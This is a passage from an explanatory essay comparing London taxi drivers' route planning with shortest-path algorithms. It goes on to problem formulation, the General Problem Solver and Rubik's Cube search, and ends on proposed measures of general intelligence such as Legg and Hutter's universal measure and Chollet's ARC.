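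The pauses also give clues to how the drivers plan. In an earlier study, taxi drivers marked the streets they considered boundaries between London's districts. Drivers in the new study named these streets faster than others. They were also faster at naming streets in Soho, the district with the clearest boundaries. Griesbauer and colleagues conclude that the drivers plan hierarchically, choosing the districts and the streets between them during the silence at the start and working out the details within each district later.

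The difference between drivers' pauses at the start of a route and near its end was similar on long and short routes. If drivers were searching ahead street by street, they should have paused much longer at the start of a 30-street route than near its end, with only a small difference on a three-street route. Drivers were slightly slower when more streets remained, so the results do not rule out some searching of this kind. The hierarchical method may come partly from training, since taxi schools teach drivers to stretch a piece of cotton across the map between the two places and choose intermediate goals along it.

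In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer and Brunec (2025) found that the complexity of the possible paths predicted which parts of a route drivers considered first in a network of more than 26,000 streets. "Precaching" means making a decision early and storing it until needed. According to the Champalimaud Foundation's *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies* (2025), drivers settle the critical junctions first, even distant ones, and then fill in the streets between them.

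The two studies agree, but they are probably not independent. Both involved 43 drivers, and the 315 routes in the Champalimaud Foundation's account equal the number for which Griesbauer and colleagues had a usable time for the opening silence. Griesbauer and colleagues excluded that silence from their main analysis because drivers spent some of it on other things, such as checking which place the recording referred to. The length of the silence is therefore only indirect evidence of what a driver decides during it.

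### The claim that taxi drivers surpass AI

Griesbauer and colleagues measured how long London taxi drivers paused. They did not test whether the drivers' routes were quicker than a satnav's, so the research does not support bold headlines about it such as Karmactive's *London Taxi Drivers’ Brains Surpass AI in Navigating 26,000 Streets* (2025). The drivers were also told to ignore congestion and temporary obstructions, which a good satnav takes into account.

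Daniel McNamee, one of the senior authors, told the Champalimaud Foundation that the team wanted to compare experts with AI algorithms, and that the algorithms could not explain what the drivers did. But an algorithm can find better routes than people do even if it explains their planning poorly, just as a pocket calculator gets more long division problems right than a child does, despite being a poor model of how the child works them out.

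The headlines also depend on a mistaken idea of how route-finders work. The University of York's press release *London cabbies’ planning strategies could help inform future of AI* (2025) contrasts the drivers with a satnav that "calculates every possible route until it gets to the destination." No practical route-finder does this, since even Dijkstra's algorithm discards whole groups of routes at once.

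The mistake may have come from a remark by Pablo Fernandez Velasco, joint first author of the precaching study. He told the Champalimaud Foundation that a minimal tree-search algorithm would have to evaluate over a billion sequences of streets for a 30-street journey. That is correct if there are two choices at each street, since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion. He was arguing that people cannot be planning this way. Karmactive turned the figure into a claim about "current AI methods", but route-finders do not plan this way either.

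The drivers' method partly resembles contraction hierarchies, which also save work by treating some junctions as more important than others. Griesbauer and colleagues cite the survey by Bast and colleagues when they introduce hierarchical planning. The program is proven to find the best route in the graph even with its shortcuts, whereas a driver who commits early to a particular bridge may miss a quicker route over another.

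The University of York also claims that the drivers use their cognitive resources far more efficiently than current technology. The drivers do plan well from memory while considering only a small part of London, but neither study compares their effort with that of a modern route-finder. McNamee, more modestly, thinks that human planning could help make programs more flexible when many features of the environment matter, and that programs working with people need a model of how people think.

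### Places a person has never visited

Human skill at finding routes depends heavily on knowing the place. Woollett and Maguire (2010), in *The effect of navigational expertise on wayfinding in new environments*, tested whether London taxi drivers could use their skill elsewhere. They showed 20 taxi drivers and 18 other men a film of two walks through Blackrock, a town near Dublin that none of them knew. The film lasted just under five minutes, and everyone watched it four times. The taxi drivers were better than the other men at putting landmarks in order along a route, and had a better overall picture of the town.

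Woollett and Maguire also showed the taxi drivers walks through a part of London into which they had inserted streets photographed in Bath. They told the drivers that builders had replaced some of the area after several buildings collapsed. The drivers learned this new district less well than Blackrock, apparently because they had to fit it into what they already knew. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used still photographs for London and a film for Blackrock, and they could not give the London test to the other men, who did not know the city well enough.

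A route-finder with a map of Blackrock is as reliable there as in London. Someone can extend the map to a new district by adding its junctions and roads to the graph, and the old part of the map does not interfere with the new.

This advantage depends on having a map, which people made by surveying the roads or by writing programs that extract them from images. The men in the experiment had only a film, which a shortest-path algorithm could not have used, and they worked out for themselves from it how the streets were connected.

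### What the comparison leaves out

All these comparisons begin after someone has chosen a destination. In the London studies, the researchers chose it. In Minneapolis–St Paul, Zhu and Levinson inferred it from where the car stopped, counting a stop as the end of a trip only if the driver switched off the engine or stayed for about five minutes. They point out that some apparent detours may have been short stops to drop off a child or buy a coffee. A parent who took a child to school on the way to work might therefore appear in the data to have missed the quickest route.

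Planning is also only part of what a driver does. In *The dynamic nature of cognition during wayfinding*, Spiers and Maguire (2008) asked taxi drivers what they had been thinking while they drove through a detailed simulation of London, and checked the answers against recordings of their eye movements. The drivers reported a wider range of thoughts than earlier studies of wayfinding had found.

A driver can notice that the map is wrong. Zhu and Levinson's data come from a project about the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi, which collapsed in 2007. Its replacement opened on 18 September 2008, about three weeks after the recordings began, and the researchers had chosen drivers whom the opening was likely to affect. The algorithm could not discover for itself that the bridge had opened. The researchers estimated road speeds separately for the periods before and after the opening so that the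 calculated routes would reflect the change.

Commercial services can detect some closures from the movements of drivers' phones, but separate programs do this and update the graph. A driver who reaches the barrier at a closed bridge can see the problem and turn round.

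## Why the algorithm can do nothing else

A route-finder's limits follow from what its program contains. The program accepts only a start, a destination and a graph with a weight on every link. It can only settle the nearest unsettled node, repeatedly, and return a list of nodes with a total weight. It can't attempt a crossword, because a clue is not a graph and so can't be entered as input.

The program stores only nodes and costs while it runs, so it cannot represent a word, a reason or a person's wishes. It discards the nodes and costs after each request, so it cannot learn from experience. No step in the procedure changes the procedure or picks a different problem.

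The phone running the algorithm is not limited to finding routes. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, provided someone gave it a description of that machine. Modern computers are machines of this kind, apart from their finite memory, which is why the same phone can play chess and edit photographs. But it does so by running other programs, which people wrote and installed.

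### Small changes that defeat it

The program also fails at tasks that look almost the same as its own. Suppose the driver of an electric car wants the route that uses the least charge. The direct road from A to B uses 2 units. The road from A up to C uses 3, and a one-way road from C down to B puts 2 back into the battery, so it counts as −2. The best route is A–C–B, which uses 1 unit overall.

Dijkstra's algorithm gets this wrong. From A it gives B a tentative cost of 2 and C a tentative cost of 3, so it settles B first and treats 2 as final. If B is the destination, it stops there. If it carries on and settles C, the road down to B gives B a cost of 3 − 2 = 1, but the algorithm can no longer change B's cost.

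Adding 2 to every link, so that none is negative, also fails because it adds more to routes with more links. The direct road now totals 4, while the two-link route through C totals 5 + 0 = 5.

The Bellman–Ford method works with negative weights, as Bast and colleagues explain, because it revisits any node whose distance has improved. Here its first round gives B a distance of 2 and C a distance of 3, and its second lowers B's to 1. Its worst-case running time grows with the number of nodes multiplied by the number of links, which makes it far slower than Dijkstra's algorithm on a large map.

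An engineer could also keep Dijkstra's algorithm and change the numbers. Of the 3 units used in the climb to C, 2 are stored as height and recovered on the way down. If the engineer subtracts 2 from the number for the road up to C and adds 2 to the number for the road down, the numbers become 1 and 0, and the algorithm correctly returns A–C–B with a total of 1. Since A and B are at the same height, the adjustment doesn't change the total for any route between them. But the engineer has to know that the hill caused the negative number, and nothing in the graph shows that C is on a hill.

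Another small change is to ask for the shortest round trip that visits every town once, which is the travelling salesman problem. The five-town map from earlier has only one such trip, A–B–D–E–C–A, and it takes 24 minutes. With 20 towns and a direct road between every pair, there are about 61 quadrillion possible trips.

In the travelling salesman problem, an algorithm cannot safely discard the longer routes to a town, because the towns still to visit depend on which ones the route has already visited. On the small map, Dijkstra's algorithm discards the direct road from A to B, but the only round trip uses that road.

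Nobody knows an exact method for the travelling salesman problem that is fast on every large map. Specialised programs have found provably best tours of tens of thousands of stops, but there is no guarantee that they could do the same for another list. A van driver told to "call at all of these" instead of "go to this one" understands at once that the job has changed, even if she cannot find the best tour either.

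### Measuring water with a route-finder

A computer scientist could reasonably object that this understates what the algorithm can do. It works on nodes, links and weights, which can represent almost anything, not just roads.

A well-known puzzle asks for exactly 4 litres of water, using a tap, a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug with no markings. Let each node be a pair of volumes, one for each jug. In whole litres there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The links are the possible moves: fill a jug, empty a jug, or pour one into the other until the first is empty or the second is full. Each move costs 1. The start is the node with both jugs empty, and the destination is any node with 4 litres in the larger jug. Dijkstra's algorithm then returns this route:

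| Move | 3-litre jug | 5-litre jug |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Fill the 5-litre jug | 0 | 5 |
| 2. Pour from it into the 3-litre jug | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Empty the 3-litre jug | 0 | 2 |
| 4. Pour the remaining 2 litres into the 3-litre jug | 2 | 0 |
| 5. Fill the 5-litre jug | 2 | 5 |
| 6. Top up the 3-litre jug from it | 3 | 4 |

Starting with empty jugs, only 16 of the 24 pairs can occur, because every move leaves at least one jug full or empty. The algorithm can reach 12 of them in five moves or fewer, and none of those has 4 litres in either jug, so the minimum is six moves. The algorithm guarantees the shortest solution here just as it does for roads.

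*Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2024) describes the jug puzzle in much the same way, using a general scheme taken from a definition that the AI pioneer Allen Newell gave in 1980. Newell defined a problem as some initial states, some goal states and some constraints on the path between them, and solving it as finding a path that meets those constraints. On that definition every problem, not just the jug puzzle, is a route-finding problem, so an algorithm that finds the best route through any graph seems rather general.

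### Who draws the map

But a person, not the algorithm, turned the jugs into a graph. This step, called problem formulation, is the part that needs breadth. It means turning a situation into options, rules and a measure that a program can work on. The person had to realise that only the volumes matter, not the shape of the jugs or the temperature of the water. They also had to rule out guessing by eye, and to see that pouring until a jug is full is useful because it leaves a known amount.

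The person also chose what to minimise. The six-move solution draws 10 litres from the tap. Another solution, which starts by filling the smaller jug, takes eight moves but draws only 9 litres. If each link's weight is the water drawn rather than 1, the algorithm returns the eight-move solution. It cannot determine whether the person needs to save time or water.

In 1969, Newell suspected that translating a problem from ordinary language into another representation "might constitute a substantial part of problem solving." Wray and colleagues, who quote this passage, add that a person generally still has to do the translation. Language models can now do some of it, although *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports that these models struggle with complex planning problems.

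The choice of formulation also affects how much searching remains. In one puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries on a bank where there are any missionaries. If the nodes record the location of each individual and the boat, there are 2^7 = 128 arrangements. If they record only how many of each group are on each bank and where the boat is, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32. Saul Amarel studied this relation between formulation and efficiency in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, and wrote that we must understand it before we can design procedures that choose the best representation automatically.

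In *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), John McCarthy was more concerned with finding a formulation that could accept the puzzle as it is normally stated than with making it easy to solve. That is closer to what a child does, who works on the puzzle without asking for details the statement leaves out, such as the width of the river or the names of the missionaries.

A sum with letters for digits, DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, shows how much a good formulation can save. Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver knows that D is 5. The other nine letters could take the remaining digits in 362,880 ways. But someone who also keeps track of carries and of odd and even numbers can avoid trying most of them:

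- In the last column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 is carried.
- In the next column, L + L + 1 gives R. Twice any number plus 1 is odd, so R is odd.
- In the first column, 5 plus G, plus any carry, gives R. G cannot be 0, so R is greater than 5 and must be 7 or 9.
- In the second column, O + E gives O again. E must then be 0, or 9 with a carry. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7.

That leaves six letters and 720 ways to assign them. Newell and Herbert Simon gave this sum to volunteers and recorded them thinking aloud. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992), an account of Newell's research, uses it to show that the same problem becomes easier once the representation includes carries and parity.

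A program could search for a good formulation the way it searches for a route, but someone would first have to specify which formulations are possible and how to score them, which is harder than formulating the jug problem.

The objection is right that the method applies very widely, but a system containing only the method need not have broad competence. Addition applies just as widely, to rent, calories and votes, but an adding machine that totals votes does not understand elections. A general method can still be one component of a much broader system. Wray and colleagues point out that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, uses a form of hill climbing, one of the simple search methods from the early days of AI.

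### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw tried to build a program that was not tied to one subject. Their first success, the Logic Theorist, proved its first theorem on 9 August 1956, but all its methods and knowledge were specific to logic. Programs were usually this narrow. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), discussing programs as theories of how people solve problems, wrote that such a program is highly specific and that someone has to modify it when the situation changes.

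They began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. They presented it at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and *Computers and Automation* (1959) printed their paper the following month. GPS works with objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. To solve a problem, GPS compares the present object with the desired one, finds a difference, and looks for an operator that reduces differences of that type. If it cannot apply the operator yet, it sets a new goal of making the operator applicable and applies the same method to that goal.

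Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate this with a journey from Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California. The main difference between the traveller's current position and the goal is more than 2,000 miles, and the operator that best reduces it is a flight. But the traveller is not at the airport and has no ticket, so getting to the airport and buying a ticket become goals too. A route-finder would need a link for every possible leg of this trip before it started, whereas the General Problem Solver (GPS) works backwards from what is missing.

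In one logic problem from the 1959 paper, GPS has to turn "R, and if not P then Q" into "Q or P, and R". It first detects that R is on the wrong side, and applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". It then detects that the goal has an "or" where the current expression has an "if". The first rule it tries does not fit, but the second turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q", and a final swap gives "Q or P".

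The same methods also proved the trigonometric identity (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. The program's inventors called it "general" because they had separated its problem-solving methods from the subject matter.

But Newell, Shaw and Simon had to supply the General Problem Solver (GPS) with the subject matter each time. For logic they gave it a notation, twelve operators, six kinds of difference, a table showing which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty. For trigonometry they replaced the expressions and operators and dropped two differences. They thought a program could easily work out the table, but GPS had no means of producing the concept of a sine.

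The paper expresses some hope that GPS might manage the common-sense thinking of everyday life. Its example is a parent whose car will not start on the way to nursery school. The parent needs a battery, which a repair shop can supply, and needs a telephone to reach the shop. But the list of operators already contains cars, batteries, shops and telephones. Laird and Rosenbloom count it as a weakness of GPS that a programmer had to provide the initial formulation. They say that a key insight in solving any problem is knowing which operators and which aspects of a situation to include and which to ignore. GPS never dealt with this directly. Simon later worked on it in a project called UNDERSTAND, and Newell in a system called Soar.

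GPS also gave up the guarantee that makes a shortest-path algorithm reliable. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but can fail, so it could miss a solution or find a needlessly long one. Newell and Simon observed that parts of the program would stick to one approach and get further and further into difficulty.

The paper ends by describing problem-solving as a battle against a space of possibilities that grows exponentially. One of GPS's methods was to solve a simplified version of the problem first and then fill in the details. If every step offers ten options, a nine-step solution is one of a billion possible sequences. Three separate three-step problems have only 3,000 sequences in total. London taxi drivers seem to save effort in much the same way by choosing districts before streets.

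### When the graph is too large

A perfect formulation is no use if the graph is too big to search. A computer can handle the 18 million junctions in Western Europe's road network, and a new bypass adds only a handful more. In many other problems, each added part multiplies the size of the graph.

Dijkstra's algorithm can solve the travelling salesman problem, for example, if a programmer redefines each node to record the salesman's present town and the set of towns already visited. Two partial routes then reach the same node only if they end in the same town and have the same towns left to visit, so the algorithm can again safely drop the longer one. This graph has about 5 million nodes for 20 towns, fewer than the road map, and nearly 8 billion for 30. Each further town slightly more than doubles the number.

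Rubik's Cube is easy to formulate as a graph. Each node is an arrangement of the coloured pieces, and each link is a quarter turn in either direction or a half turn of one of the six faces, which makes 18 possible moves. But according to *God's Number is 20* (Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues, 2010), the Cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 positions, which is 2.4 trillion times the number of road junctions in Western Europe.

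Dijkstra's algorithm scanned about 4 million junctions a second in the test on the European map. At that speed it would take more than 300,000 years to go through every position of the Cube. Storing one byte for each position would use 43 billion gigabytes.

Searching from both ends makes the problem much easier, but still harder than finding a route on a road map. From any position, 18 others are one move away, 243 are two moves away and 3,240 are three moves away. Each further move multiplies the number by about 13, until most positions have been reached. About 251 billion positions lie within ten moves, so two searches that met in the middle might each have to cover 14,000 times as many nodes as there are in the road map of Western Europe.

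People call the method that always finds the shortest solution "God's algorithm". The number of moves it would need for the hardest position is God's number. Weisstein, in *God's Number*, notes that this is the diameter of the Cube's graph. It is 20 if a half-turn counts as one move and 26 if a half-turn counts as two. Tomas Rokicki and Morley Davidson proved the second figure in August 2014, according to *God's Number is 26 in the Quarter-Turn Metric*. The two figures are equally correct because people choose how to count moves, as they choose whether to measure a road in minutes or kilometres.

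### Yudkowsky's argument from the Cube

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the Cube in a dispute with Holden Karnofsky about what a very capable planning program would have to be like. Karnofsky had sketched a program that would predict the outcome of every possible action and report the best action, much as Google Maps reports a route. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky objected that even Google Maps does not check every possible route. Its designers need a clever search method, and a good method for roads depends on a good estimate of the remaining distance.

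He argued that there is no perfect way to look at two positions of the Cube and tell how many moves separate them. Anyone can calculate exactly where a given sequence of moves leads and how long it is, but being able to evaluate each option is not enough to find the best one.

Yudkowsky claimed that a human brain cannot produce a 20-move solution to the Cube with the planning ability it was born with. People produced such solutions anyway, without redesigning their brains, by understanding the Cube's deep structure and writing a program that uses a different and better method than the brain's own. Yudkowsky concluded that a planning program could find better solutions than humanity had found only if it could do original computer science research and write its own code.

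His dates are right. The Cube had been on sale for about 15 years when Michael Reid proved in January 1995 that one position, the "superflip", needs 20 moves. Another 15 years passed before Rokicki and three colleagues proved, in July 2010, that no position needs more.

His statement that nobody could compute the minimum solution to all Cubes was true of the full set of positions, but a good desktop computer of the time could find the shortest solution to a single random position in about three seconds. At the rates Rokicki and colleagues give for their fastest program, finding the shortest solution to every position would have taken such a computer around 17,000 years, even after using the Cube's symmetries. They did not do this, because they needed only to show that each position had a solution of 20 moves or fewer.

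The 30 years of research went into proving that a 20-move solution always exists, though he also wrote as if they had gone into finding one. Finding one for a particular Cube was far easier, and the same desktop computer could do it for 3,900 random positions a second.

Yudkowsky's claim about human brains is harder to assess. Methods that people can memorise typically take more than 40 moves, according to Rokicki and colleagues, which supports him. But most positions need only 17 or 18 moves, so a 20-move solution is usually not the shortest possible, and some competitors in fewest-moves contests have found solutions of 20 moves or fewer. They have an hour, pencil and paper, and techniques that other people worked out by studying the Cube. His claim therefore holds better for unaided planning than for everything a person can do without a computer. The contests are another example of people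 getting round the limits of their own planning by studying the problem.

The 2010 proof shows what studying the problem involved. Rokicki and colleagues first used group theory to divide the positions into about 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each, so that each set would fit into the memory of an ordinary computer. A solution to one position also solves its rotations and mirror images, up to 48 positions in total. Using this and a few similar arguments, they reduced the number of sets to about 56 million. They also accepted any solution of 20 moves or fewer instead of looking for the shortest, which made the program 500 times as fast. The remaining work would have taken one desktop computer 35 years, but Google's spare machines finished it in a few weeks.

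Each of these steps changed the problem before any search began. A shortest-path algorithm given the Cube's graph would start settling nodes and run out of memory. It could not use the symmetry unless a person rewrote the graph.

No single person did all of this, however. Rokicki and colleagues name twelve people who narrowed the gap between the lower and upper limits from 1981 onwards. Morwen Thistlethwaite proved that 52 moves were enough, and others lowered the number over the next three decades, sometimes by only one or two moves. In May 1992 Reid lowered it to 39, and Dik Winter lowered it to 37 the next day. When Yudkowsky describes what humanity can do with the Cube, he is describing people who could read and improve on one another's work. Most individuals, including most Cube owners, could not have written the program.

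## What general intelligence is and how it can be measured

Few people doubt that a typical person has general intelligence and a route-finding algorithm does not, but it is hard to express this difference as a number. Someone has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each one, and whether learning a task matters more than already being able to do it. A route-finder can score anything from zero to full marks depending on these choices.

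### Which tasks count

Suppose a test has four tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. A specialist scores 1 on one task and 0 on the others, while a generalist does moderately well on all four.

| | Planning a drive | Crossword | Cooking dinner | New card game | Average, equal weights | Average, 0.9 on the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

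The generalist scores 0.6 however the four tasks are weighted, as long as the weights add up to 1. The specialist's score equals the weight given to planning a drive. With equal weights the generalist therefore wins easily, by 0.6 to 0.25, but the specialist wins whenever planning a drive has a weight above 0.6. Such a weight might be reasonable for a haulage firm, but not for a family looking for an au pair.

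Weighting all tasks equally is not neutral either, because the scores then depend on how the examiner divides up the tasks. If the examiner replaces "planning a drive" with five tasks, for routes by car, lorry, bicycle, wheelchair and on foot, the test has eight tasks. The specialist does five perfectly and scores 5/8, or 0.625, which is more than the generalist's 0.6.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that every choice of this kind is arbitrary. They argue that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, some Model Y that is about as plausible will always give a very different figure.

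### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

A measure of general intelligence can include all tasks, which avoids having to choose a list of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes measuring how well an agent achieves goals across all environments that a computer could simulate.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses the number of heads each time someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps the coins when it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

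The measure is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, again from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
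- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one millionth.
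- Υ(π), the sum of weight times reward over all environments, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward the use of this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, and an examiner would mark 58 as wrong, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 for the kth number fits the first four and gives 58 as the fifth.

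A route-finder does very badly on this measure. It would earn nearly the full reward in an environment that supplied maps and rewarded short routes, but that environment needs a fairly long description and so has a tiny weight. In other environments, the program would earn no more than an agent that did nothing useful. Legg and Hutter reason the same way about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They rank it below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action that has brought the highest rewards.

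The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple environments, though not all of them. One environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its last one, and the learner fails there because its table does not record its previous action. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then get a larger one for sliding down. The learner looks only one step ahead, so it mostly rests. Giving it a longer memory and letting it look further ahead solves both problems, so its score rises, as it should under a measure of intelligence.

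Legg and Hutter do not settle how people would score on their measure. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning programs might do just as well. Their measure therefore does not use people as the standard of generality, but it also gives little information about competence in the particular world where people live.

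Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K for every input. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could do so. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings of 0s and 1s in order, find the first with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. But by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, so the 10,000-bit program cannot exist.

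A computer can still approach K from above by running more short programs for longer and recording each shorter description it finds, but it can never be sure that it has found the shortest. This is why *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and looks for a practical approximation.

Legg and Hutter defend their definition of intelligence even though nobody can apply it exactly. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians also define through Kolmogorov complexity. If we defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. A fixed list of tasks for measuring intelligence has the same weakness.

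The weights are harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the reference computer, so choosing one is a less obvious way of choosing the weights. Changing the computer changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for any reasonable choice. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million. If the reference computer were contrived to have a one-bit command for the map environment, that environment would have a weight of a half, and a route-finder would score about 0.5 out of a possible 1.

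### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every possible problem had the same weight, all methods would have the same average performance. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this for search algorithms in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

Their theorem covers a finite set of options and a finite set of values. A problem is a function f that assigns a value to each option. An algorithm examines the options one at a time, uses the values it has already seen to choose the next one, and never examines the same option twice. Let d be any sequence of m values that it might see. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

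Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over all possible functions f. Averaged equally over all problems, every algorithm has the same chance of seeing any given sequence of values. Any measure of success that depends only on those values therefore has the same average for every algorithm, including one that picks options at random.

Three petrol stations, A, B and C, illustrate the theorem. Each has either a high or a low price, so there are eight possible combinations. A driver has time to visit two stations and wants to find a low price. If all eight combinations are equally likely, visiting A and then B succeeds in six of them. Every other plan also succeeds in six, even one that picks the second station according to the price at the first, because the price at one station gives no information about the prices at the others.

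Some researchers conclude that general intelligence is impossible because no system can be better than the rest at everything. Others usually reply that real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. Suppose three petrol stations, A, B and C, each have either a high or a low price. C is next to a motorway, A is furthest from it, and prices never fall as the driver gets nearer the motorway. Only four combinations are then possible: all low, only C high, only A low, and all high. If these are equally likely, a driver who can visit just one station finds a low price three times out of four at A but only once in four at C. A driver who knows how prices change near the motorway can therefore do better than one who chooses at random.

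Route-finding depends on structure of this kind. The grid town described earlier, 20 blocks by 20, has about 138 billion direct routes between opposite corners. If the routes had unrelated travel times, a program would have to check every one to be sure of finding the quickest. But routes share streets, and 840 stretches of street determine all 138 billion travel times. Dijkstra's algorithm exploits this by reading the travel times of individual stretches from the map. The theorem covers only algorithms that can learn about an option solely by examining it, so it does not apply to Dijkstra's algorithm.

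The reply refutes the claim that the theorem rules out general intelligence, but it does not show that any particular system is general. To be general, a system must suit the regularities that the world has. The theorem does rule out general intelligence in one ambitious sense, which is being better than every alternative whatever the problems are.

### Acquiring skills

A programmer could write a separate program for each task in a test, such as the crossword and the card game, and join them together. The combined system might beat the generalist without ever learning anything. For this reason, the AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring skill alone is a mistake. He wrote that experimenters can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system itself can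 generalise.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. His definition takes account of four things:

- scope, the range of tasks involved
- generalisation difficulty, how far the tasks go beyond what the system has already met
- priors, the knowledge it starts with
- experience, how much practice or data it needs

A route-finder's skill comes entirely from priors, because people wrote its procedure and drew its map. It acquires no new skill, so it has no intelligence by this definition, however fast it is. People do much better. In Woollett and Maguire's experiment, volunteers learned some of the layout of Blackrock from about 20 minutes of film. But they also had decades of experience of other towns, which a fair comparison with a machine would have to take into account.

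Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to make such comparisons fairer. The test assumes only a stated set of priors, chosen to be as close as possible to those people are born with. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the second grid might always be the mirror image of the first.

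Chollet's definition separates learning from stored answers better than a list of skills does, but it leaves out much of what people admire in an intelligent person. A retired doctor may learn new software slowly and still make better diagnoses than a quick student. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole "sprawling intuitive notion". Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition includes both accumulated knowledge and flexible reasoning, which psychologists call crystallised and fluid intelligence. They see only arbitrary ways to weigh one against the other.

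The definition is also hard to turn into a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence. AI models have nearly reached the maximum score on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and its designers have released harder ones, including ARC-AGI-3 (current models' scores are covered in the next section). *PotARCin* (2026) therefore asks whether a model that solves a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related tasks. For example, a child who understands "mirror the picture" should also be able to mirror a larger one.

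A highly accurate system is not necessarily efficient. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey that compares cost with performance, systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand. Cost is only a rough guide to efficiency in Chollet's sense, because a system could use a lot of electricity to learn from very little experience.

### A measure of generality for individuals

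Psychologists have a measure of general intelligence called *g*. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and *g* is the common factor that accounts for this. It describes the pattern of scores in a group of people, so it cannot show how general one person or one program is.

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) propose a measure of an individual's generality that is separate from its capability. They start from the fact that any agent with limited resources will fail at some level of difficulty. An agent is fully general, in their sense, if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, even a low one.

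This differs from having similar scores on every task. In their example, two agents both average 0.625 on six tasks. By their account, the first is less general, even though it scores something on every task and the second fails two completely. The first agent fails every item in one of four subject areas, including the easy ones, while the second fails only difficult items.

A quiz with 40 puzzles shows how the calculation works. It has ten puzzles at each of four levels of difficulty, half about numbers and half about words. One contestant solves every number puzzle and no word puzzles. The other solves every puzzle at the two easiest levels and none above them.

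| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number specialist | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Generalist | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Let ψ(h) be the proportion of puzzles that a contestant solves at difficulty h. The contestant's capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve of ψ(h), with each difficulty level one unit wide. The specialist solves half the puzzles at each of four levels, and the generalist solves all the puzzles at each of two levels. They are equally capable, since 4 × 0.5 and 2 × 1 both equal 2.

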